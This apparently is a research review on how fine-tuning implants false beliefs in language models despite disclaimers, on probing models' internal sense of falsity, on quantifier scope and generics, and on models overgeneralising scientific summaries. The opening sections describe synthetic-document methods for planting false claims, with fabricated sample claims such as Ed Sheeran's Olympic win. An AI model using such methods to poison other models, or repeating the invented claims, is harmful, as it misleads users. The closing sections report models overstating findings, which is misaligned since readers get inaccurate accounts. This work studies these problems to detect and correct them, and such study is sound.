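In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with six fabricated claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that described it as true, then added several sentences at the start and end saying that the content was false and should not be believed. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each claim's documents,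 continuing its training on this smaller collection. Safety researchers use this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, to give models particular beliefs or values.

The team then asked 50 questions per claim and calculated the belief rate, the share of answers that agreed with the claim. Some questions were open-ended, others were fill-in-the-blank, and others tested whether the model was only repeating the documents.

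Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents with warnings raised its average belief rate from 2.5% to 88.6%, only slightly below the 92.4% reached with documents that had no warnings. Adding more reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the original model had the same documents in its prompt, its belief rate was only 15.3%, so it could understand the warnings.

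Specific corrections lowered belief more. When the documents also gave the true version of events, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, the belief rate was 39.9%, with the highest rates for the more plausible claims. Putting the negation inside the sentence lowered it most. In new documents that treated a claim as a myth and used sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief rates were 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

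The 7% came from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. In open-ended answers, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Leaving words related to dentistry out of the loss reduced the rate to 1.6%, so most of the remaining "belief" was probably just an association between the name and the profession.

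These results suggest that models learn a negation much more reliably when it is part of the claim. But the new documents also contained arguments against the claim throughout, while the earlier ones contained a long, consistent story in which it was true.

### Labels for fiction and low probability

Mayne and colleagues also tried four other qualifiers on the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including labelling the claim as fictional and giving it a 3% probability of being true. The average belief rate rose from 12.0% to over 97% in every condition, even when qualifiers surrounded each sentence that mentioned the claim.

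The probability label is the closest of these tests to a hedge, and the model failed to learn it. But the label was outside the sentences, which still stated the claim flatly. A model might learn something different from "Ed Sheeran may have won" than from "Ed Sheeran won, and there is a 3% chance that this is true". Belief rates also don't measure confidence directly, because a model that learned the claim is probably true and one that learned it is certainly true might both affirm it in most of their answers.

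### Disclaimers and the plausibility of a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already found that disclaimers in training documents do little to stop models from learning false claims. They implanted 24 false facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. These ranged from made-up recent events to "egregious" errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One disclaimer stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one also identified the false parts.

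Both disclaimers reduced the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimers.

The apparent credibility of the source also made little difference. Attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody produced similar levels of belief. This experiment changed only the names and affiliations, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to an explicit statement that a source is unreliable.

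Two differences may explain why disclaimers weakened belief in egregious facts here but hardly affected the story about Ed Sheeran. A singer winning a sprint is absurd, but it contradicts far less of what a model has learned than a new law of gravity would. Mayne and colleagues had also changed how they produced documents, which they thought made the claims easier to implant.

One method that Slocum and colleagues tried did prevent the model from believing the false claim. They trained it on conversations that began with instructions, called a system prompt, that gave the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. Without those instructions, the trained model no longer went along with the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers.

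A simpler explanation is that the claim was already in the prompt, so the model could predict the conversation by copying from it, and training was less likely to store the claim in the model's weights. A short experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of their paper supports this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and excluded it from the loss. The model still trained on whole documents as its replies, but it did not come to believe the claim at all, so an instruction to pretend may be unnecessary.

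### Why training favours the claim

To investigate the cause, Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in two phases on the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they combined the documents full of warnings with 150 questions and answers that did not support the claim. The model learned to predict the documents while denying the eruption. In the second phase, they continued training on the documents alone, and the belief rate rose quickly.

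They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards representing such claims as true, meaning that training tends to settle on this solution even when another fits the data. The best evidence is that the loss on new documents of the same kind fell to 1.12 both with and without the questions, so denying the claim did not make the documents harder to predict.

The return of the belief is weaker evidence, because models can lose a newly learned way of answering when training stops reinforcing it, whatever the claim. Running the second phase on unrelated text would show how quickly the denials fade on their own. Mayne and colleagues also say their explanation is partial, since it doesn't account for where the bias comes from.

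A forum post, *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, describes the problem as a failure to learn conditionally. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that it may exploit flaws in its tasks, hoping that it won't learn to do so without permission. This often works fairly well. In a comment, Ivanov cites a test in which it cut the unwanted behaviour from 79% to 37%. It is puzzling that a short permission can limit what a model learns when long warnings about a false claim cannot. One reply suggests that such text limits how far a lesson spreads to other behaviour but doesn't keep the model from learning the exact content of the documents.

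### What probes find after fine-tuning

A model that repeats a false claim could still represent it as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with truth probes trained on ordinary statements. In models fine-tuned on documents without disclaimers, the probes usually labelled the implanted claim true and the correct version false, except for the most egregious claims.

But the probes gave similar results when a persuasive system prompt merely asserted a claim, and models often abandoned such claims when challenged. So a "true" reading from this kind of probe doesn't show that a belief is stable.

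In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate true claims from false ones, including the implanted claims. They tested each implanted claim with a probe that had not been trained on it. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

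Even the successes may not mean that the model represented the claims as false, because one probe could have detected the style of the synthetic documents instead. That probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed, and the documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

### A readout of words for falsity

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief without training a truth probe. To get a single model that would treat any statement in a special prompt tag as its own knowledge, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing each fact in the tag before its document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model followed the tagged fact without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions about facts not seen in training, up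 from 9%.

Their falsity readout uses the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. At layer *l*, a fitted matrix J⁽ˡ⁾ converts the activation h⁽ˡ⁾ into the coordinates of the final layer, and the model's output stage then scores every token in the vocabulary. The readout is

F⁽ˡ⁾ = average number of falsity words among the ten highest-scoring tokens,

where the average is over token positions and facts. If "wrong" and "false" are both in the top ten at one position and no such words appear at the next three, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The list has 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's activations point to words in both languages.

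The table shows the readout at the end of the tag, averaged over layers 16 to 28. At this point, the model has read the fact but has not started to answer.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
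| Trained to follow the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to follow the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model clearly represents false facts as false. Fine-tuning on one fact removes the signal of falsehood for that fact but leaves much of it for others. The model trained to follow the tag represents false facts in almost the same way as true ones.

To check whether fine-tuning had merely made the lens unreliable, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same result. But training also reduced the readout for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The models had therefore become less likely to flag false statements in general, not just those in the tag.

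The readout also does not reliably measure belief in individual facts. The trained model still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But a fact's readout barely correlated (0.03) with how often the model kept asserting that fact. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so higher readouts tended to go with weaker belief.

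A low readout does not show whether the model treats a claim as certain, because the word list does not include words such as "unproven", "maybe" and "unlikely". Adding them would be a simple way to look for hedges, but the training documents would also have to change, since the last editing step removed any hedging from them.

Both studies applied these internal measures to models trained without disclaimers. No one appears to have published such measurements for a model fine-tuned with warnings, so it isn't known whether its activations retain any trace of the warnings.

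### Whether artificial documents resemble ordinary training text

In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, several readers doubted that the effect would be as strong in ordinary training. One objected that models know Harry Potter isn't real, although they have read a lot of text that describes him as if he were. Mayne and colleagues replied that many other documents make clear that he is fictional. They also recalled an experiment in which half of the documents supported a claim and half negated it within the sentence. For the most absurd claims, the negations outweighed the support, and belief was close to zero.

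Another objection was that the model in *Negation Neglect* saw one claim over and over. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of text, so a model that predicts a false story regardless of context will do worse on other documents. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) makes the general point that when a model is trained on a narrow set of text, the loss doesn't constrain most of its behaviour, which can then change in unusual ways.

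The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, may also matter. Sutradhar and Roger found that at their lowest rate, the model followed a false fact only when it was in the tag. At two higher rates, the model also came to believe the fact without the tag. This supports a suggestion from the discussion to repeat the experiments at rates closer to those of ordinary training.

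Commenters also asked whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Mayne and colleagues found similar results with adapters of different sizes, but had not tried training all the weights. They suspect that models have rarely seen documents with so many warnings and haven't learned how to handle them. A small attempt to teach a model this gave mixed or negative results. Ivanov expects somewhat weaker effects in replications, simply because this was the first paper on the subject.

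One reader defended the models by arguing that if someone goes to great lengths to deny that Julius Caesar invented the spork, we may suspect that somebody believes he did. Another reader pointed out that this can't explain why "the following is false: X is Y" teaches a model something so different from "X is not Y".

### Hedged claims in scientific text

The nearest natural example is a retracted paper, which often stays online with a short notice above the original text. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models incorrectly classified the article as not retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 other articles.

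These models may never have seen the retraction notices, and Thelwall did not test whether they treated the papers' conclusions as true. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted conclusion but identified the retraction when asked about the study itself. They did not pursue this because training data may also contain the original paper without the notice, and articles about the retraction.

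Models can learn from markers of uncertainty if these are common in training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic reasoning that marks individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with more than about 300 million parameters, reasoning with mostly uncertain markers led to answers with 15% to 20% fewer factual claims. A smaller share of those claims was correct, and one model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.41. The markers therefore carried information about the model's answers. The experiment did not test whether models learn that a particular claim in the training text was uncertain.

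If the results on negation carry over to hedges, a model reading a scientific paper would probably learn the "may" in "the drug may reduce pain" more readily than a warning three pages later that the study had only 40 patients. Many limits on claim scope appear in a methods or limitations section, while the title states the finding without them.

This prediction is uncertain because "may" works differently from "not". "Ed Sheeran did not win" contradicts "Ed Sheeran won", but "the drug may reduce pain" is compatible with "the drug reduces pain", so a model could drop the "may" without contradicting the text. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning three copies of a model on findings about an invented drug. The training documents would include "may" in the sentence stating the finding for the first copy, put it in a separate caveat for the second, and omit it for the third. Researchers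 could then ask each copy how certain the finding is and which patients it covers.

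## Quantifiers, generic statements and scope

A model that keeps the "may" in "the drug may reduce pain" can still misrepresent how many patients the finding covers. Quantifiers carry that information, and their effect depends on how they combine with other words. For example, "All the patients did not improve" can mean that no patients improved or only that some didn't. Generic statements such as "the drug helps patients" don't specify how many patients it helps.

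Models now handle many quantified sentences well. There is much less evidence about what happens inside them, and almost none about scope.

### Quantifiers as relations between sets

Linguists often treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets, an approach that *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) traces to Barwise and Cooper (1981). In the sentences below, *A* is the set of patients, *B* is the set of people who improved, and *n* gives the number of members in a set.

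| Sentence | Relation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| All patients improved. | A ⊆ B | Every patient is among those who improved. |
| Some patients improved. | A ∩ B ≠ ∅ | At least one patient improved. |
| No patients improved. | A ∩ B = ∅ | The two sets have no member in common. |
| Most patients improved. | n(A ∩ B) > n(A \ B) | More patients improved than did not. |

"Many" and "few" also depend on context. Twelve recoveries out of 40 would be many for an incurable disease and few for a headache.

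These relations determine which changes to a sentence keep it true. "Some patients over 65 improved" entails "some patients improved", so a summary can drop "over 65" without saying anything false. Dropping it from "all patients over 65 improved" is an overclaim, because younger patients may not have improved.

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines a quantifier as downward monotone if a true sentence stays true whenever the second set, *B*, shrinks. "No" has this property, since "no patients improved" entails "no patients improved quickly". Sentences with "all" and "some" instead stay true when *B* grows, so "all patients improved quickly" entails "all patients improved".

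In conversation, "some" usually conveys more than its literal meaning. "Some patients improved" is literally true if everyone improved, but listeners tend to infer that not everyone did, because the speaker could have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. A summary that changes "some" to "some but not all" therefore states something the source only suggested.

### Two readings of the same words

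When a sentence has two operators, such as a quantifier and a negation, either one can apply to the other. "Every farmer owns a donkey" has a surface reading, in which the operators apply in the order of the words, and an inverse reading:

Surface: ∀y [farmer(y) → ∃x (donkey(x) ∧ owns(y, x))]

Inverse: ∃x [donkey(x) ∧ ∀y (farmer(y) → owns(y, x))]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". On the surface reading of "Every farmer owns a donkey", each farmer owns a donkey, possibly a different one, while on the inverse reading they all own the same one.

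"All the patients did not improve" also has two readings:

Surface: ∀x [patient(x) → ¬improved(x)]

Inverse: ¬∀x [patient(x) → improved(x)]

The first means that nobody improved, and the second means that not everybody did. If 25 of 40 patients improved, the first is false and the second is true. Summarizing the result as "the drug helped nobody" would be a serious error if the researchers meant the second.

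The surface reading is the stronger claim about the patients but the weaker one about the farmers, because farmers who share a donkey each own a donkey. A model can't find the correct reading by always choosing the stronger claim.

### How well models choose a reading

*Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models choose the reading of an ambiguous sentence that most people prefer. World knowledge often determines which reading people prefer. For example, "every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" suggests many burgers, while "every conference attendee attended a networking event" suggests one event. The models read 153 sentences whose preferred reading people largely agreed on, and for each sentence chose between two statements that fitted different readings.

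GPT-4 chose the preferred reading 98% of the time, compared with about 90% for individual people. It could score higher than individuals because the majority's choice counted as correct. But GPT-4 still scored 75% when it saw only the two statements without the ambiguous sentence, so much of its score reflected which statement was more plausible in general. Llama 2 7B scored higher without the sentence (67%) than with it (58%).

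The results were similar on a larger set of 837 sentences. GPT-4 scored 96% on this set, but it had generated most of the new sentences. About a fifth of the set combined a quantifier with a negation, as in "I didn't pass all of my exams". There is no separate score for these sentences.

A second experiment tested whether models recognise that both readings are available. "Bachi usually meets two professors" could continue with "He likes those two professors" (*F₁*) or "It's a different pair each time" (*F₂*). Each ambiguous sentence *S* had a similar control sentence *S_c* that allowed only the first continuation. The score was

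α = log [P(F₁ | S_c) / P(F₂ | S_c)] − log [P(F₁ | S) / P(F₂ | S)].

If a model assigns *F₁* and *F₂* equal probability after *S*, but makes *F₁* 20 times as likely as *F₂* after the control sentence *S_c*, its score α is ln 20, or about 3. The 13 models tested had positive scores on 76% to 92% of the 110 sets of sentences. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to ambiguity than it seems, because a model could get a positive score just by assigning *F₂* a low probability after the control sentence, which rules it out.

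Models did much worse when asked about the ambiguity directly. GPT-4 correctly answered only 64% of true-or-false questions about what such a sentence can mean. Kamath and colleagues suggest that models can use a distinction in context without being able to describe it.

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared English with Chinese, which linguists have traditionally said allows only surface readings. They placed each sentence after a story that fitted one reading and measured the sentence's surprisal in seven small or older models. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models favoured the surface reading, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", four of the seven models favoured the inverse reading in English, whereas people favour the surface reading even more strongly than for the first sentence. Only the two BERT models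 consistently treated inverse readings as less likely in Chinese than in English.

The stories themselves may explain the reversal. A story in which each child climbs a different tree fits both the surface reading of the first sentence and the inverse reading of the second. The models might assign a higher probability to any sentence about children and trees after such a story. Measuring the surprisal of an unambiguous sentence after each story would test this.

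*Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (2026), a later version of the study, also gave models the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker and found that this influenced their behaviour. If a persona can change which reading a model prefers, that preference doesn't depend on the sentence alone.

### "Most", "few", "all" and "some"

Early tests of quantifiers often measured something other than quantifier comprehension. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, re-examined a finding that larger models are worse at understanding "few". In the original test, models were supposed to rate "mail" as more likely than "oil" after "Most postmen carry", and "oil" as more likely after "Few postmen carry". Gupta removed the quantifiers and got almost the same scores. The test had mainly measured how strongly models associate postmen with mail, and this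 association grows with model size.

Gupta then kept the final word the same and changed the quantifier. "Mail" should be less likely after "few" than after "most", and "oil" should be more likely. Accuracy rose with model size, but the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, reached only about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In another of Gupta's tests, larger models seemed to handle "most" worse than smaller ones. The test scored models on whether adding "most" to "Postmen carry" made "mail" more likely as the next word. But "postmen carry mail" is a generic, which already expresses a strong generalisation, so it is unclear why adding "most" should make "mail" more likely.

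Only some of the more recent models do well on "all" and "some". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, gave ten vision-language models, which process images as well as text, simple questions about sets of objects. When asked whether all the blocks in a set of 20 were red, the models almost always answered "no" correctly if only 12 were red, but many also answered "no" if all 20 were. A tendency to answer "no" would explain both results. Only two models, Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on every type of question.

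These questions don't test scalar implicature, because they use "some" only when some but not all of the objects have the property. Asking whether some blocks are red when all 20 are would distinguish the literal meaning from the inference. The literal answer is "yes", but a model that interprets "some" as "some but not all" would answer "no".

### Why "the drug helps patients" has no fixed quantity

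Suppose 15 in 100 patients recover with a drug and 5 in 100 recover without it. A doctor could reasonably say that the drug helps patients, even though most who take it don't recover. The same sentence would be fine if 90 in 100 recovered with the drug. Its truth depends partly on how the recovery rate with the drug compares with the rate without it.

A rule that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's judgements shows how this can happen. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, used it as their human reference:

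A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C).

*A* is how acceptable people find a generic, from −3 to +3. *P* is prevalence, how common they expect the property to be in the group, from 0 to 100. *C* is cue validity, how strongly the property points to that group rather than a similar one, from −3 to +3. When *C* is 0, increasing prevalence from 10 to 90 raises the predicted rating from −1.41 to 1.79. When *C* is 2, the predicted rating is already 0.71 at a prevalence of 10 and rises only to 2.31 at 90. People can therefore accept a generic about a rare property if the property is distinctive, as in "mosquitoes carry malaria".

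The twelve models that Abassy and colleagues tested combined prevalence and cue validity broadly as people do, though often less clearly. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement factually true, but were also higher for properties characteristic of a group. For example, most of the larger models, like people, rejected "Canadians are right-handed".

Researchers have also tried to find the quantifier that best matches a generic. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) put "all", "most" or "some" before each of 970 generics from the web and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a model to predict. "All" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%.

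Whether models appear sensitive to quantifiers depends on which words the surprisal measure includes. Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, found no strong sensitivity. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues got the same result when they measured surprisal over the whole sentence, but found a clear effect when they measured only the words after the verb. Individual results can still look odd, as when "some" was the best fit for "Ocean currents carry water over long distances", although the sentence describes ocean currents in general.

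In 2026, several of the same researchers argued in *Generics are not quantificational* that generics don't encode a quantity, because models assign different probabilities to generics and to quantified sentences. If they are right, the best-fitting quantifier, such as "most" or "some", is only the closest paraphrase of a generic and not part of its meaning.

Models often treat generics as stricter than they are. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to expect that Tweety flies, but this doesn't strictly follow, because Tweety could be a penguin. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were right on 59% to 87% of questions about reasonable expectations, but on only 25% to 61% of those where they had to recognise that a conclusion didn't strictly follow. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and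 colleagues, 2024) also found that models overgeneralise from generics.

But models don't treat generics exactly like "all". Padmanabhan and colleagues told the two successful Qwen models that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an invented property, such as the "T9 hormone", and asked whether a particular bear has it. The probability of "yes" was highest after "all", lower after the generic and lowest after "some", the same order found in children and adults. These results are compatible, since "yes" could be less likely after a generic than after "all" and still be the most likely answer.

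### Evidence from the activations

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared six kinds of sentence in Qwen3-VL-8B to see whether this order reflects differences in the activations. They paired "all bears" with "every bear", "some bears" with "certain bears", and the generic "bears are daxable" with "a bear is daxable". They plotted the activations at the last token along the two directions of greatest variation.

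In early layers, the six kinds of sentence overlapped. From about layer 13 of 36, they began to group by meaning, and at layer 18 each pair with similar meanings formed its own cluster. "Every bear is" and "a bear is" are both singular, but the model grouped each with the plural sentence that had a similar meaning, so grammar does not explain the clusters.

The clusters suggest that the model represents differences between quantifiers, and that these representations partly transfer to new wording. But without a trained decoder, the result can't pass the decoding or transfer test. "All" and "every" also appear in similar contexts, so the activation might carry a general trace of the word without representing how many bears the claim covers. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, and they note that they haven't shown that the model uses these differences.

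Abassy and colleagues did intervene, but on judgements of generics rather than on quantifiers. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found directions for factors such as prevalence, cue validity, factual truth and "overreach", the model's judgement that a statement claims more than is warranted. They added each direction to the activations at the end of the question and measured how the model's acceptability rating for the generic changed.

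The effects generally matched the meaning of the directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prevalence direction raised the rating by 1.23 points per unit of steering, and the truth direction raised it by 1.88. The overreach direction lowered ratings in all six models, which is evidence that the directions don't just push the model towards higher numbers. This effect ranged from −0.88 in Mistral-7B to −0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama it was −0.16, not much larger than the −0.09 from a random direction.

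The directions therefore pass much of the intervention test for one task, rating a generic without context. They don't show how the model represents a generic's range. The overreach direction also concerns what the model represents as true about the world, but a summary can overreach its source even when the broader claim is true.

A study of "any" and "ever" looked for downward monotonicity, a more abstract property that quantifiers share with other words. "No student has liked any" sounds natural, while "the student has liked any" does not. Many contexts that allow "any" are downward monotone in some way, including the description of the group after "all", as in "all of the students who showed any interest". A model that represented this property could use one mechanism for "no", "all" and "if".

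Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching, mainly in Pythia 1B, to look for a mechanism shared by eight constructions that allow "any". The important attention heads and MLPs differed across the eight. The same few attention heads were important in a range of constructions with words like "who", so the method can find a shared mechanism. The result for "any" is evidence against a single signal for monotonicity in this small model. But the eight constructions included questions, which allow "any" without being downward monotone, so a smaller group of the constructions could still share a signal.

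### A syllogism circuit that may not need quantifiers

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* by Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) describes the most detailed circuit for sentences with quantifiers. They prompted GPT-2 Medium with text such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the logit of the right answer, "C", with that of "B".

Early attention heads favour "B" because it has already appeared in "All A are B" and the model tends to repeat it. Other heads detect that "B" appears twice. A head in layer 11 then suppresses "B", and later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt. Removing this circuit of heads lowered performance, and keeping only these heads restored it. The circuit also worked when "All ... are" became "Each ... is".

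This is strong evidence about how the model links the letters but weak evidence about how it handles "all", because Kim and colleagues located the circuit by changing the letters and never changed the quantifier's meaning. The model could get the right answer by following the chain from A to B to C and ignoring "all". The chain is valid with "all", because A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C entail A ⊆ C, but not with "some". For example, some men are parents and some parents are women, but no men are women. One could test whether the model ignores "all" by giving it premises with "some" and checking whether the circuit still promotes "C".

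The accuracy figures also suggest that word order matters more than logic. Two of the other syllogisms combine "All B are C" with either "Some B are A" or "Some A are B", and both lead to "Some A are C". The two versions of the second premise are equivalent, since both mean that A and B overlap. But the model was right 84% of the time with "Some B are A" and 43% with "Some A are B". The latter contains the phrase "some A are", which also begins the conclusion, so the model can wrongly complete the conclusion by repeating "B". Accuracy was only 4% on one syllogism with "no".

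### An experiment to look for scope

Kamath and colleagues did not establish where or how models represent scope, and no later study appears to have located such a representation or swapped it between sentences. Doan and colleagues excluded quantified negation from their work on polarity. Public databases contain sparse features labelled "quantifiers", but a feature that responds to the word "all" would be active on either reading of "All the patients did not improve".

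An experiment could fill this gap by keeping the sentence the same and changing only how the model interprets it. A question before the sentence could favour one reading without giving away any facts. For example, the reply "All the patients did not improve" suggests that none did if the question was "Did any of the patients improve?", but only that some didn't if it was "Did all of the patients improve?" The model would then judge whether several claims follow from the sentence.

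| Claim | If none improved | If not all improved |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 7 did not improve. | Follows | Does not follow |
| Not every patient improved. | Follows | Follows |
| Patient 7 is over 65. | Does not follow | Does not follow |

Researchers should first check that both people and the model change their answers about the first claim when the opening question changes. If the model always chooses the same reading, there is no second reading to swap in.

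The next step would be to copy the activation at the full stop of the ambiguous sentence from one version into the other. The claim comes after that point, so the activation can't contain the model's answer about it. Copying from the "none" version into the "not all" version should make the model answer that the first claim follows and leave its other two answers unchanged. Researchers could start with the whole activation, then use distributed alignment search to find a smaller part that has the same effect.

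That search needs testing on new sentences with different quantifiers, such as "every" and "each", and different nouns and verbs. Kumon and Yanaka found that its results varied considerably when the vocabulary changed, while those from ordinary activation patching were consistent.

Researchers would need to rule out other explanations. The copied activation might carry the opening question instead of the reading. To test this, they could use the same two questions before "None of the patients improved", which has only one reading. If the activation carries the reading, the swap should then have no effect. They could also test random directions of the same size, and swaps between prompts with the same reading, to see how much any disturbance changes the answers.

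The activation might also represent how strong the claim is. We can test this because the surface reading is the stronger one for the patient sentence but the weaker one for the farmer sentence. Copying the swapped part of the activation from the patient sentence to the farmer sentence should make the model less willing to conclude that the farmers share a donkey if that part represents surface scope, and more willing if it represents strength.

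A final control would separate scope from word order. On its surface reading, "A donkey is owned by every farmer" means that all the farmers own the same donkey. Researchers could copy the candidate representation from the surface reading of "Every farmer owns a donkey" into this sentence. If the representation encodes "the first quantifier takes scope over the second", the model should conclude that the farmers share a donkey. If it encodes "'every' takes scope over 'a'", the model should allow each farmer to own a different one.

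If a swap at the full stop fails, the model might still represent scope, because it might keep both readings until it processes the claim. Researchers should therefore repeat the swap at each token of the claim, although a successful swap near the end could transfer the answer instead of the reading.

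## Using internal states to detect and correct overclaiming

A model overclaims when it states an answer more firmly than its own confidence justifies, for example by writing "It's Bournemouth" when half of its other sampled answers name a different city. It also overclaims when it states a finding more strongly or broadly than the source it is summarising, however confident the model is.

Each kind of overclaiming needs its own comparison. Let *d* be the decisiveness of a claim in a summary, *c* the model's confidence in the claim, and *e* the decisiveness with which the source states it, each measured from 0 to 1. The summary goes beyond the model's confidence if *d* is well above *c*, and beyond the source if *d* is well above *e*. It also goes beyond the source if it covers people or conditions that the source leaves out, even when *d* and *e* are equal.

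Suppose two summaries both state flatly that a drug reduced pain.

| Situation | *d* | *c* | *e* | *d* − *c* | *d* − *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study is cautious, but the model believes the finding | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The study is confident, but the model doubts the finding | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

A monitor that flags gaps above 0.3 between the confidence expressed in the wording and the model's own confidence would miss the first summary, which overclaims, and flag the second, which reports the study accurately. Hedging the second summary would misrepresent the study, although the model could add its own doubts in a separate sentence.

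The first situation may be common. Peters and colleagues found that chatbots rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople and experts did. They suggest this could be why models use so many generics in summaries. If so, a model's internal uncertainty would often be low when its summary drops a "may".

### How often summaries go beyond their sources

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. It classed a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action. The table shows how often newer models' summaries of the medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion when the abstract had none.

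| Model | Plain request (%) | Request for accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Across all the models, asking them not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this explanation. The models may not treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy, which could explain why the request didn't help, but not why it made generalised conclusions more likely. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

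For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', but the ratio of frequencies is smaller. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, 76% of the models' would have.

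The study measured wording and did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. It also coded whole texts, so a summary with more claims had more chances to contain a generalised claim. Some of the changes clearly matter, though. One abstract said that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses, the period and the comparison.

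Many of the overgeneralised claims still contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests", so adding another hedge would not fix them.

Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with 2026 models. Newer models were not reliably better in their tests. In the medical set, LLaMA 2 produced 31 more generalised summaries than there were generalised abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3 produced 69 more.

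### Rhetoric that outruns the evidence

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, April 2026) looked for a related problem by comparing 75 argumentative texts by four recent models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. A language model marked the rhetorical devices in each text and separated hedges that tie a claim to evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but doesn't tie the claim to evidence.

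The models' texts had about 11 instances of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, twice as many as either human group. Their rate of genuine hedges was between those of the experts and the other writers. Bakhshi combined the counts into a divergence score,

*D* = *R* × *P* / (*G* + 1),

where *R*, *P* and *G* are the numbers of rhetorical devices, performed hesitations and genuine hedges per sentence. The average was 0.017 for models and 0.009 for experts.

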